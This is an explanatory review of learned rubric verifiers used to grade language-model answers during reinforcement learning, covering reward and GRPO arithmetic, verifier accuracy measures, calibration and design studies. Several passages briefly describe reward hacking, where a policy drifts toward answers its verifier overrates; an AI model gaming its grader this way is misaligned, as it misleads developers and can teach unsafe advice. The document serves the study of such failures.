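# Learned verifiers as graders of language-model outputs: how verifier accuracy relates to the quality of the trained model

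## How a rubric verifier turns an answer into a reward

Reinforcement learning is one of the last stages of training a modern language model. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a separate procedure gives each answer a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and each answer it writes during training a rollout. The reward used to come either from a model trained to predict human preferences or from a program that could check the answer exactly. Since 2025, developers have also used a second language model, called a learned verifier, to determine which criteria on a written list the answer meets. Its mistakes become errors in the reward, so anyone who builds or buys a verifier needs to know how much its accuracy affects the quality of the trained model.

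### Where exact checks stop

In mathematics a program can compare the final result with an answer key, and in coding it can run unit tests, which are small programs that call the new code and check its output. Training on checks like these is usually called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) credits the Tülu 3 project with introducing the method and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with making it popular. The method is inexpensive and leaves little room for dispute, but it needs questions whose right answers a program can recognise.

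Most medical advice can't be graded against an answer key. Two good replies to the same patient may not share a sentence, and a reply with the right diagnosis can still omit a crucial warning. In law, the right answer also varies by country. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,100 finance and law tasks from 182 professionals, with prompts spanning 114 countries and dependencies. No answer key can settle whether a particular contract clause is enforceable or how to structure a merger to limit liability.

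One option is to test only what a program can check, but such tests become less faithful measures of the quality they are meant to represent. Mehta and colleagues give the example of IFEval, a widely used benchmark of instruction following with 25 kinds of checkable constraint, such as word counts and forbidden characters. A model can pass by writing nonsense that meets the constraints, for example by avoiding commas and the letter "c". The other option is a preference model, which learns from pairs of answers that people have ranked. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that such models overfit to length, formatting and the annotators' habits, and need large numbers of comparisons.

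Rubrics were used to evaluate models before they were used to train them. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for judging the answer to one particular prompt, and an answer either meets each criterion or does not. In May 2025 a team at OpenAI published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with 48,562 criteria written by physicians, to grade finished models. In July of that year two groups turned lists of this kind into a training signal. Gunjal and colleagues used the graded rubric directly as the reward for each rollout. They also point out that the older method, an exact check, is a special case of theirs, equivalent to a rubric with one criterion of weight one. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a similar method that used automatically generated checklists for 130,000 instructions to score and rank answers, then trained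 the model on the ranking.

### One training step

Suppose that a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. An invented rubric for this prompt might have four lines:

- **+5**: warns that ibuprofen together with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding
- **+3**: tells the patient to ask a doctor or pharmacist first
- **+2**: suggests paracetamol as an alternative
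- **−4**: states that an occasional dose is harmless

A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so an answer "meets" it by committing that fault. This inversion is easy to misread, and verifiers have to handle it too. In PRBench the weights run from −10 to +10, and one of its negative criteria penalises an answer for discussing a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question.

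In training, the policy first writes several answers to the same prompt, which differ because they are sampled randomly. The example has four answers; Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 per prompt, and Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) sampled 8 in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. The verifier then receives the prompt, an answer and a criterion, and returns 1 if the answer meets the criterion or 0 if it doesn't. To make fewer calls, Plesner and colleagues had their verifiers judge up to three criteria at a time.

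Say that answer 1 warns of bleeding and sends the patient to the pharmacist, but adds that an occasional dose is harmless. It meets the +5, the +3 and the −4. HealthBench combines such verdicts as follows:

reward = (sum of the weights of all met criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

For answer 1 that is (5 + 3 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.4. An answer with every merit and no fault scores 1. An answer with the fault and nothing else scores −0.4, so the scale has no fixed floor: it depends on how many faults the author of the rubric thought of. Akyürek and colleagues therefore give a second version, which shifts and stretches the scale so that the worst possible answer scores 0 and the best scores 1:

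normalised reward = (sum of the weights of all met criteria − sum of the negative weights) ÷ (sum of the positive weights − sum of the negative weights)

Answer 1 now scores (4 + 4) ÷ (10 + 4) = 0.57. They normalise to make scores comparable. Without normalisation, adding negative criteria to a rubric or rewriting a merit as a fault lowers the average score even if the answers are the same. With it, the score doesn't depend on whether a criterion is worded as a merit or a fault. If the last line of the example read "does not state that an occasional dose is harmless" and carried +4, answer 1 would earn 8 points out of 14, which is again 0.57. Gunjal and colleagues word criteria positively in the version of their method that adds up weights, and they divide by the sum of all the weights.

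Other teams combine verdicts differently. Mehta and colleagues use the share of required criteria that an answer meets and allow separate terms for bonuses and penalties. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the verifier the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which leaves the weighting of the criteria to the verifier.

The next step turns rewards into something the training algorithm can use. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor needed a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with the others in its group:

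advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage means the answer scored above its group's average. If the other three answers score 0.8, 1.0 and 0.2, the group's mean is 0.6 and its standard deviation is 0.316.

| Answer | Criteria met | Reward | Normalised reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5, +3, −4 | 0.4 | 0.57 | −0.63 |
| 2 | +5, +3 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
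| 3 | +5, +3, +2 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| 4 | +2 | 0.2 | 0.43 | −1.26 |

These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by four. The sample formula divides by three and would give about ±0.55 and ±1.10. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, the group size and the diversity of the group's rewards among the factors that affect the advantage estimate.

Both versions of the reward give the same advantages. Within one prompt they differ only by an added constant and a positive scale factor, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes both. Plesner and colleagues trained on the plain version for HealthBench and the normalised version for PRBench. Because they standardised rewards within each group, this choice affects the reported scores but has almost no effect on learning.

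Standardising has drawbacks, though. If all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If they score almost the same, dividing by the small standard deviation inflates the remaining differences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out this bias for questions that the policy nearly always or nearly never gets right. For example, if four answers all deserve 0.8 and a verifier wrongly credits one of them with the +2, that answer's advantage rises from 0 to 1.73, which is higher than the advantage of the best answer in the table. A wrong +5 would have given the same advantage.

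In the last step, GRPO updates the policy. It assigns an answer's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in that answer, then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its old value in a single update. Many set-ups also add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but Plesner and colleagues trained without an effective one. The slightly changed policy then writes answers to new prompts.

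Answer 1 therefore becomes less likely as a whole, including its correct warning about bleeding. Each answer has been reduced to one number by the time of the update, so Mehta and colleagues are generous in describing rubric rewards as detailed feedback on which aspects of a task succeeded or failed. Having many criteria helps because answers can earn partial credit. If the reward had been 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for anything else, answers 1, 2 and 4 would all have received −0.58, and the policy would have learned nothing about why answer 2 is better than answer 4.

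### One wrong verdict

Suppose the verifier now misses the fault in answer 1. It still gets 15 of its 16 judgements right (four criteria on each of four answers), but the reward of answer 1 rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and its advantage goes from −0.63 to +0.33. Training then makes the policy more likely to tell a patient on warfarin that an occasional dose of ibuprofen is harmless. The other three advantages also change, even though the verifier judged those answers correctly, because the mean and standard deviation of the rewards have changed.

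Other mistakes do less harm. The table sets several against each other.

| What the verifier gets wrong | Correct verdicts out of 16 | Advantages of answers 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | −0.63, 0.63, 1.26, −1.26 |
| Misses the fault in answer 1 | 15 | 0.33, 0.33, 1.00, −1.67 |
| Credits answer 1 with suggesting paracetamol | 15 | −0.17, 0.51, 1.18, −1.52 |
| Never credits the paracetamol criterion | 14 | −0.30, 0.90, 0.90, −1.51 |
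| Marks the fault in every answer | 13 | 0.33, 0.33, 1.00, −1.67 |

A verifier that never credits the paracetamol criterion makes two errors, yet every advantage keeps its sign. The verifier that misses a single fault is more accurate but pushes answer 1 in the wrong direction. Marking that fault in every answer takes three errors and has the same effect as missing it once, since a deduction from all four answers cancels out. These are hand-picked mistakes in one small group. Over thousands of prompts, a more accurate verifier will probably make fewer of the damaging mistakes too, but the arithmetic does not guarantee it. Plesner and colleagues similarly point out that F1, a common summary of agreement on single criteria, does not measure whether the weighted rewards give competing answers the right relative advantages.

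### Whose verdict counts as correct

The example assumed that someone knows the true verdicts. In practice nobody has them for open-ended answers, and Plesner and colleagues distinguish three things. The true verdict is the one an infallible grader, which they call the oracle, would give on each criterion. The training verifier is the model whose verdicts supply the reward. The reference judge is a stronger model, or a panel of them, that researchers use to check training verifiers and score the finished policies. Plesner and colleagues call their reference judges "golden" verifiers, and other authors write "gold-standard". Both names overstate the judges' accuracy. The three judges this team used, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, returned the same verdict on 81.5% of 454 HealthBench criteria. A criterion is either met or not, so at least one judge was wrong on each of the remaining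 18.5%.

Cost is an obstacle to training with the reference judge, even if it is the better grader. A HealthBench run in this study generated 8 rollouts for each of 120 prompts at each of about 100 steps, or about 96,000 answers. At the 11.6 criteria per task in the team's cost sample, grading those answers would take roughly 1.1 million verdicts for a single policy. Plesner and colleagues used their reference judges only for checking and final scoring, and used other models, most of them far cheaper, for the rewards.

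That makes the choice of training verifier a practical matter, and people usually assume that accuracy should guide it. Plesner and colleagues give the example of two students, one whose teaching assistant marks 30% of the homework wrongly and one whose assistant marks 10% wrongly. Most people would expect the second student to learn more. The same question for language models is whether training with a more accurate verifier produces a better policy.

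To test directly how verifier accuracy affects the trained model, one can train two copies of the same policy on the same prompts with the same algorithm, change only the verifier, and score both results with a reference judge. Verifier accuracy is usually measured on a fixed set of answers that some model wrote before this training began. During training, each update moves the policy towards whatever the verifier scores highly, which can include answers that the verifier overrates and was never tested on, a failure known as reward hacking.

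## Measuring a verifier's accuracy and calibrating its verdicts

To measure and calibrate a verifier, evaluators sample answers from the policy before training, get reference labels for every criterion, and count the verifier's errors. They then correct for those errors or retune the verifier, and repeat the process as training changes the answers. Counting errors is easy, but getting the labels right is harder because no reference judge is always correct. The choice of measure also matters, because two verifiers can have the same accuracy when one mostly accepts bad answers and the other mostly rejects good ones.

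### Sampling and labelling

A verifier's error rate depends on the answers it grades, so a rate measured on someone else's benchmark is only a rough guide. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested candidate verifiers on answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small model they later trained. They used 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, with the majority verdict of three frontier models as the reference. Plesner and colleagues compared their reference judges on a much smaller sample of 454 HealthBench criteria, applied to Qwen3 8B's answers to 40 tasks.

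If a verifier is right 80% of the time, an accuracy estimate from 454 independent verdicts would have a 95% margin of error of about ±3.7 points. The real margin is wider because verdicts on the same answer are not independent. For example, a verifier that misreads one paragraph may get three criteria wrong. A two-point lead on a sample of this size is therefore weak evidence that one verifier is more accurate than another.

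The sample should include several answers to each prompt, because GRPO learns from how the verifier ranks them. Missing verdicts are also worth counting. Of the 52 candidate verifiers that Plesner and colleagues screened, one scored 100% accuracy based on a single criterion, because it failed to return a verdict on the other 99.1%.

### Same accuracy, different errors

Suppose a set of answers truly meets 400 of 1,000 criteria. A lenient verifier passes all 400 but also wrongly passes 100 of the 600 unmet criteria, while a strict verifier fails all 600 but also wrongly fails 100 of the 400 that were met.

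| Measure | Calculation | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct verdicts ÷ all verdicts | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | correct "met" verdicts ÷ all "met" verdicts | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Recall (true-positive rate) | correct "met" verdicts ÷ criteria truly met | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| False-positive rate | wrong "met" verdicts ÷ criteria truly not met | 0.17 | 0 |
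| False-negative rate | wrong "not met" verdicts ÷ criteria truly met | 0 | 0.25 |
| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Youden's J | recall − false-positive rate | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Observed pass rate | "met" verdicts ÷ all verdicts | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Chance agreement in the formula for kappa is how often the verdicts would match the truth if the verifier kept its pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. It is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50 for the lenient verifier and 0.54 for the strict one.

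Both verifiers make 100 mistakes, but J is lower for the strict one because its mistakes fall on the smaller group. A verifier that passes everything or fails everything has a J of zero. F1 can mislead here because passing all 1,000 criteria gives an F1 of 0.57, which looks like partial skill. Some studies report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. Others report balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of met and unmet criteria that the verifier gets right, which equals (1 + J) ÷ 2.

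A verifier's accuracy also changes as the policy improves, even if its two error rates stay fixed. Suppose training raises the number of criteria truly met from 400 to 800. The lenient verifier is now 97% accurate and the strict one 80%, but their J values are still 0.83 and 0.75. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that Collot and colleagues recommend J for choosing judges for this reason. J also determines how much of the training signal remains after the verifier's errors.

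A published "false-positive rate" may be a share of all criteria, in which case it can't be used directly to calculate J. For GPT-4o-mini on science answers, Mahmoud and colleagues list 75.8% agreement, 19.8% false positives and 4.4% false negatives. These add up to 100%, so they are shares of all criteria. If the answers truly met 40% of the criteria, the false-positive rate as defined in the table would be 33%, the false-negative rate would be 11%, and J would be 0.56.

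### Correcting the pass rate

The lenient verifier reports a pass rate of 50% and the strict one 30%, when the truth is 40%. Anyone who knows the two error rates can undo this. Some "met" verdicts come from criteria truly met and some from false positives, so:

observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect diagnostic tests, the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

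true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ J

This gives (0.50 − 0.167) ÷ 0.833 = 0.40 for the lenient verifier and (0.30 − 0) ÷ 0.75 = 0.40 for the strict one.

The formula corrects only the average. It gives an estimate of how many of the lenient verifier's 500 "met" verdicts are wrong, about 100, but doesn't identify them. Applying the formula to each verdict doesn't help training either. Each "met" would count as 1 and each "not met" as −0.2, which shifts and scales the rewards of all answers to a prompt in the same way, and GRPO's standardisation removes that change. The correction is therefore useful for reporting how good a policy is, but the policy still trains on the same mistakes.

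A single pair of error rates can also hide large differences in accuracy between kinds of criteria. Using *RubricEval*, their benchmark for graders, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o was right on 79.0% of criteria about style and tone but only 61.3% of those about the order of items. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the true- and false-positive rates in its estimate and offers a version in which those rates can differ across kinds of output.

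The correction becomes less reliable when J is small, because it divides every sampling error by J. A one-point error in the observed rate becomes a 1.2-point error in the corrected rate for the lenient verifier, but a 10-point error for a judge with a J of 0.1. When J is that low, Fiedler advises treating every estimate with more caution rather than switching to another formula.

### How many human labels a judge can save

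Another method avoids dividing by J. It uses human labels for a small sample and verifier verdicts for both that sample and a large one. The estimate is the verifier's pass rate on the large sample plus the average difference (human label minus verifier verdict) on the small one. For the lenient verifier, that is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Using the verdicts reduces the number of human labels needed for a given precision, by an amount that still has to be determined.

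*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method that removes the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge supplies. The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With unlimited verdicts and the best weighting, n human labels give as precise an estimate as n ÷ (1 − ρ²) human labels would without the judge.

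In the running example, ρ is 0.82 for the lenient verifier, so 300 human labels combined with its verdicts give the same precision as 900 labels alone, a factor of three. The strict verifier's factor is 2.8. Both factors exceed two because the verifiers are right far more often than the policy. If training then raises the number of criteria truly met to 900 while the strict verifier still wrongly fails 100, its accuracy is again 90%, no higher than the policy's own success rate, and its factor falls to 1.8. In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, Dorner and colleagues saw factors above two only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. Rubric training often benefits from a similar gap because it pairs a small policy with a larger verifier, but the advantage shrinks as the policy's success rate approaches the verifier's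 accuracy.

### Criteria, scores and rankings

A verifier's agreement with the reference can be measured at three levels: its verdict on a single criterion, the weighted score it gives an answer, and its ranking of different answers to the same prompt. Training depends on the ranking, but most published figures report agreement on single criteria.

Suppose a rubric has one criterion worth 6 points and nine worth 1 point each, for a total of 15. Answer A meets the 6-point criterion and four of the 1-point criteria, so its correct score is 10/15, or 0.67. Answer B meets six of the 1-point criteria, so its correct score is 6/15, or 0.40. One verifier makes a single mistake, crediting B with the 6-point criterion. Another fails to credit either answer for three 1-point criteria that both meet.

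| Verifier | Correct verdicts out of 20 | Score of A | Score of B | Average error in score | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 20 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0 | A |
| Credits B with the heavy criterion | 19 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.20 | B |
| Never credits three light criteria | 14 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.20 | A |

As in the warfarin example, the more accurate verifier is the harmful one, while the other preserves the exact gap between the answers. The two verifiers' scores have the same average error, so checking scores would not reveal the difference either.

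One can check how a verifier orders answers by taking every pair of answers to the same prompt and counting how often the verifier and the reference prefer the same one. A correlation over all answers to all prompts is a poor substitute. Nearly every answer to an easy prompt scores well, so even a verifier that ranks the answers to each prompt at random can correlate well with the reference.

Comparisons between finished policies have a similar problem. A judge with 90% agreement might be lenient with one policy's answers and strict with another's, and score them at 50% and 30% when both meet 40% of their criteria. Dorner and colleagues show that this is the worst case, because at an agreement rate of r each estimate can be off by at most 1 − r in either direction. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only for policies whose true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). Top models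 often differ by a few points, so guaranteeing their order would require agreement above 99%.

This is a worst case, but milder versions occur. When answers from Llama-3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, were used as the answer key, the ranking of ten leading models was badly scrambled. The paper also describes a case in which the ranking reverses completely. The judge grades yes-or-no questions by its own answers, and every model under test correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus others. Each disagreement with the judge is then a correct answer marked wrong, and better models disagree more often, so they score lower.

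### How far the references agree

All of these measures depend on the reference labels being correct. HealthBench included a comparison of model verdicts with physicians' verdicts, and Plesner and colleagues cite it among the evidence that frontier models can match the agreement between humans on some grading tasks. Because physicians also disagree with each other, a model can match their level of agreement and still give wrong verdicts.

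The three reference judges in that study each graded the 454 criteria three times, and the majority counted as the judge's verdict. Agreement between pairs was as follows:

- **Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro**: 90.8% (kappa 0.81)
- **Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5**: 87.9% (kappa 0.75)
- **GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro**: 84.4% (kappa 0.67)

The three judges had similar pass rates, between 38.5% and 41.2%, but they disagreed on 18.5% of the criteria. At least one judge is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average accuracy is at most 93.8%, even if every unanimous verdict is correct. Two experts in rubric data checked 50 of Opus's verdicts and found no mistakes, but a judge with a 6% error rate would make no mistakes in a sample of that size about one time in twenty.

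Mahmoud and colleagues also compared their judges with medical and science experts, using about 3,200 labels in each field. The three judges on their panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) reached 79.4 to 81.3 macro-F1, which the researchers place within the range of agreement between human raters reported in HealthBench and PRBench. The answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from the policy in training, so the comparison tests the judges' general competence, not their accuracy on that policy's answers.

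The same test included the two models that supplied training rewards. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 80.2 and 80.1, level with the panel. Human labels therefore support ranking GPT-OSS-120B above GPT-4o-mini, but they give no reason to think that a panel member grades better than GPT-OSS-120B, so a verifier that disagrees with the panel isn't necessarily wrong.

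### RubricEval and the hard cases

Pan and colleagues built RubricEval to test judges on individual instruction-following criteria. Each of its 3,486 items has an instruction, a real model's answer, a criterion and a reference label. Four models first graded whole checklists, and the team discarded every criterion on which the models agreed. The same models then graded each remaining criterion separately and gave reasons. If they now agreed, the item went into the EASY set (2,034 items). If they still disagreed, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the reasons and graded the item, which entered the HARD set (1,452 items) only if those two agreed.

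The benchmark therefore leaves out the ordinary cases. On the EASY set, balanced accuracy ranged from about 64% for Llama-3.1-8B to 90% for Qwen3-235B. On the HARD set, GPT-4o scored 56.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7% (J values of 0.12 and 0.11), barely better than chance. Gemini 3 Pro reached 83.0%, and o3 scored highest, at 84.8%, though o3 had helped make the labels. The labels matched those of human annotators on 85% of a random sample of 160 items, so small gaps between the leading judges don't mean much.

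The team also found that GPT-4.1 reached 82.2% balanced accuracy when it graded one criterion per call and wrote a rationale, compared with 70.4% when it graded the whole checklist at once. Qwen2.5-32B reached 77.4% and 69.9%, respectively. In both formats, writing a rationale before the verdict added 6.7 to 9.0 points.

The advantage of single-criterion grading is probably exaggerated, because the benchmark contains only items on which whole-checklist grading had produced a dispute, and its labels come from grading one criterion at a time. On medical answers with human labels, Mahmoud and colleagues found that switching between the two formats changed their judges' agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points.

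Reported scores depend heavily on the choice of judge and prompt. Three judges graded the same answers from Qwen2.5-7B. When they graded against the whole checklist at once without a rationale, their scores ranged from 55% to 80%. When they graded one criterion at a time with a rationale, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%.

### Retuning the verifier

To improve the rewards themselves, developers have to change individual verdicts, and the simplest way is to change the prompt. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a prompt that named and described a bias raised the accuracy of Gemma 4 26B from 0.510 to 0.748 on a test of authority bias, the tendency to favour answers that appeal to authorities. Asking the same model to criticise its first judgement and decide again raised its accuracy on a verbosity test from 0.764 to 0.916. Both methods require someone to know which bias to look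 for. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that developers cannot use a judge's comparisons alone to separate the quality of answers from the judge's preferences about presentation. They can use a few trusted labels to test whether a proposed correction holds.

Developers can also adjust the decision threshold. Many verifiers can supply a probability that a criterion is met, and the default is to pass anything above 0.5. Suppose the lenient verifier, at a threshold of 0.8, passes 380 of the 400 criteria truly met and only 30 of the other 600. Its J rises from 0.83 to 0.90. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so the right setting depends on which mistakes do more harm in training. Developers should choose the threshold on one part of the labelled sample and test it on another, or the improvement will look larger than it is.

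The probability can also serve as the verdict. If a verifier puts 0.7 on the token "yes" and 0.3 on "no", the criterion earns 0.7 of its weight. For a score from 1 to 10, the verdict is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Fractional verdicts break ties between answers that would otherwise earn the same reward. They need to be calibrated first, so that about 70% of the criteria that receive 0.7 are actually met. Some commercial interfaces do not return token probabilities. When a verifier reasons at length before giving its verdict, the reasoning often already determines the answer, which leaves the probability close to 0 or 1.

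Fractional verdicts also create more small differences in reward, which GRPO's standardisation inflates. If four answers meet every criterion but receive rewards of 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 because the verifier is slightly more confident about some than others, their advantages range from −1.34 to +1.34.

Repeated grading takes several verdicts on the same criterion and keeps the majority. If each verdict is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time. But most worrying errors are systematic, and repetition can make these more common. A verifier that wrongly accepts a half-met criterion in 90% of attempts will accept it in 97% of three-verdict majority votes. Taking three verdicts also triples the number of calls.

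Human adjudication is most useful where models disagree. On 506 difficult items with human labels, Pan and colleagues found that four judges were right 96.6% of the time when unanimous, but their majority vote was right only 69.5% of the time when they split. Arbitration by two more models raised accuracy on the split items to 85.4%. In the HealthBench sample, people would read 84 of the 454 criteria if they were sent only the disputed ones. They should also check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, because models can make the same mistake, and labels from disputed items alone would make the verifier look less accurate than it is.

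Pan and colleagues found that all four language-model judges they analysed had trouble checking format and structure, and suggest that fixed rules may work better for these checks.

### Measuring again during training

A verifier's J can depend on which model wrote the answers it grades. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade two small models' answers to biology exam questions. Its J was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's, with a 95% interval that included zero. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, showed a similar gap, 0.53 against 0.18. In mathematics the gaps were much smaller, and Fiedler could not distinguish them from chance.

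Training changes the policy's answers too, so the verifier's error rates measured on the first sample may no longer apply. When Fiedler applied one correction to both models' biology answers, one estimate of the difference between the models was confidently negative, although the true difference was positive. In his simulations, a large enough shift in J made the borrowed correction worse than no correction.

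The remedy is to label a fresh sample at intervals and recalculate both error rates. Fiedler points out that showing the old error rates still hold takes new labels, which offsets part of the labeling saved by reusing a correction.

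## Building a verifier, and what each choice did to the trained model

Besides adjusting a prompt or a threshold, developers who want fewer grading errors can give the verifier a rubric instead of asking only for a score, train a model to grade, have a program do some of the checking, or train the model that writes the rubrics along with the one that applies them. Each choice may make the verifier more accurate and may also improve the policy trained with it. Most studies measured only one of these effects, or changed something else at the same time.

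### One overall score or a checklist

The simplest verifier reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues compared this direct score with four other rewards:

- a score from 1 to 10 that the verifier gives after seeing a reference answer
- a checklist of four general criteria, the same for every prompt, such as whether the answer is concise
- a checklist written for the prompt, with a separate verdict on each criterion and a weighted sum
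- the same prompt-specific checklist, which the verifier reads as a whole before giving one score from 1 to 10

Each run trained Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps on about 20,000 medical or 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. GPT-4o and o3-mini used reference answers to write a checklist for each prompt, averaging 7.5 criteria.

The single score based on a whole checklist worked best. It beat the direct score by up to 31% (relative) on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Its lead over the score based on a reference answer was small. The general checklist did worse than the prompt-specific ones because it missed what each question required. GPT-4o-mini also graded the trained models on HealthBench, so part of the 31% may reflect answers that suit this grader. The 7% is easier to trust because GPQA-Diamond has an answer key.

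These results support showing the verifier a rubric, but not asking it for a separate verdict on each criterion, since the version that did so came second. Gunjal and colleagues suggest fixed weights are hard to tune. They set theirs by hand, at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

A rubric written from a reference answer also gives the verifier information that direct scoring does not. In a second experiment, the team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, tested on 1,000 others, and varied the information given to the verifier.

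| What the verifier saw besides the prompt and answer | Policy's HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric made from a reference answer added 12. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method clearly beat the reference-answer score, but their table shows a difference of 0.3 points. One recipe, apparently unchanged, scored 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% in another, so a gap of about a point, such as the one between the physicians' rubrics and the model-written ones, means little.

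The rubric didn't have to come from a strong model. When different models wrote rubrics without reference answers, the trained policies scored between 31.1% and 34.2%. GPT-4o's rubrics gave the best result, but rubrics from a 7B Qwen model still gave 31.9%, about 8 points above the direct score. Covering more criteria seemed to matter more than weighting them. The full rubric gave 37.2%, compared with 34.9% for a rubric with only the essential criteria and 38.8% when the labels marking each criterion's importance were removed.

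Gunjal and colleagues also tested whether rubrics make small judges more accurate. They used o3 to degrade 3,027 physician-approved answers, for instance by removing a safety warning, and counted how often a judge scored the original higher. Rubrics improved every judge, especially the smallest ones. Some of this gain probably came from the test's design, because the best rubrics were based on reference answers, which were probably the same approved answers the judges were supposed to prefer. Rubrics made without a reference answer still beat direct scoring, but by a smaller margin.

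The team then trained policies with four of these judges.

| Verifier | Policy trained on direct scores | Policy trained on scores with a rubric | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 25.4% | 26.2% | 0.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 24.9% | 25.0% | 0.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 22.0% | 26.7% | 4.7 |

The 7B judge gained the most from a rubric in training, as it did in the accuracy test. With a rubric, it trained a better policy than the 14B and 32B judges did, although larger judges were generally more accurate in the test with degraded answers. This order could be due to chance, because each combination has only one score and the differences are a point or two. The scores span 2.9 points with a rubric and 3.4 without, which gives little support to the claim that rubrics make the choice of judge matter less.

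### Prompting a model or training one

GPT-4o-mini was an off-the-shelf model that followed a grading prompt. A developer can instead fine-tune a verifier on examples of correct verdicts. A team at Meta did this for instruction following in *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). Experts wrote 1,645 test conversations with rubrics of up to 20 criteria, covering long lists of instructions, instructions from earlier in a conversation, and rules in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). For training, the team fine-tuned one model to write rubrics and another, using verdicts by human annotators, to apply them.

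Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight model, gained 6.7 points on the AdvancedIF test after training with this system. A separate model, o3-mini, graded the test, which lowers the risk that the policy had only learned to get high scores from its training verifier. He et al. also report that their fine-tuned verifier did better than prompted models. But the 6.7-point gain came from the whole system, which included new rubrics and extra criteria meant to discourage reward hacking, so it doesn't measure how much the better verifier contributed.

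AdvancedIF gives credit only to answers that meet every criterion, which makes the score very sensitive to grading errors. If an answer has seven criteria and a judge is right on each one 95% of the time, with independent errors, the judge will pass only 70% of fully compliant answers. A reward based on the share of criteria met would be much less sensitive, since one wrong verdict would lower a compliant answer's score by a seventh.

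In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier without new human verdicts. They had Qwen3-32B grade pairs of answers from OpenRubrics, a public dataset that records which answer in each pair is better. They kept the gradings that agreed with the recorded preference and fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-8B to imitate them. Developers also use this method, called distillation, to train judges of overall quality. Accuracy on 1,500 pairs rose from 86.3% to 93.2%, which halves the error rate.

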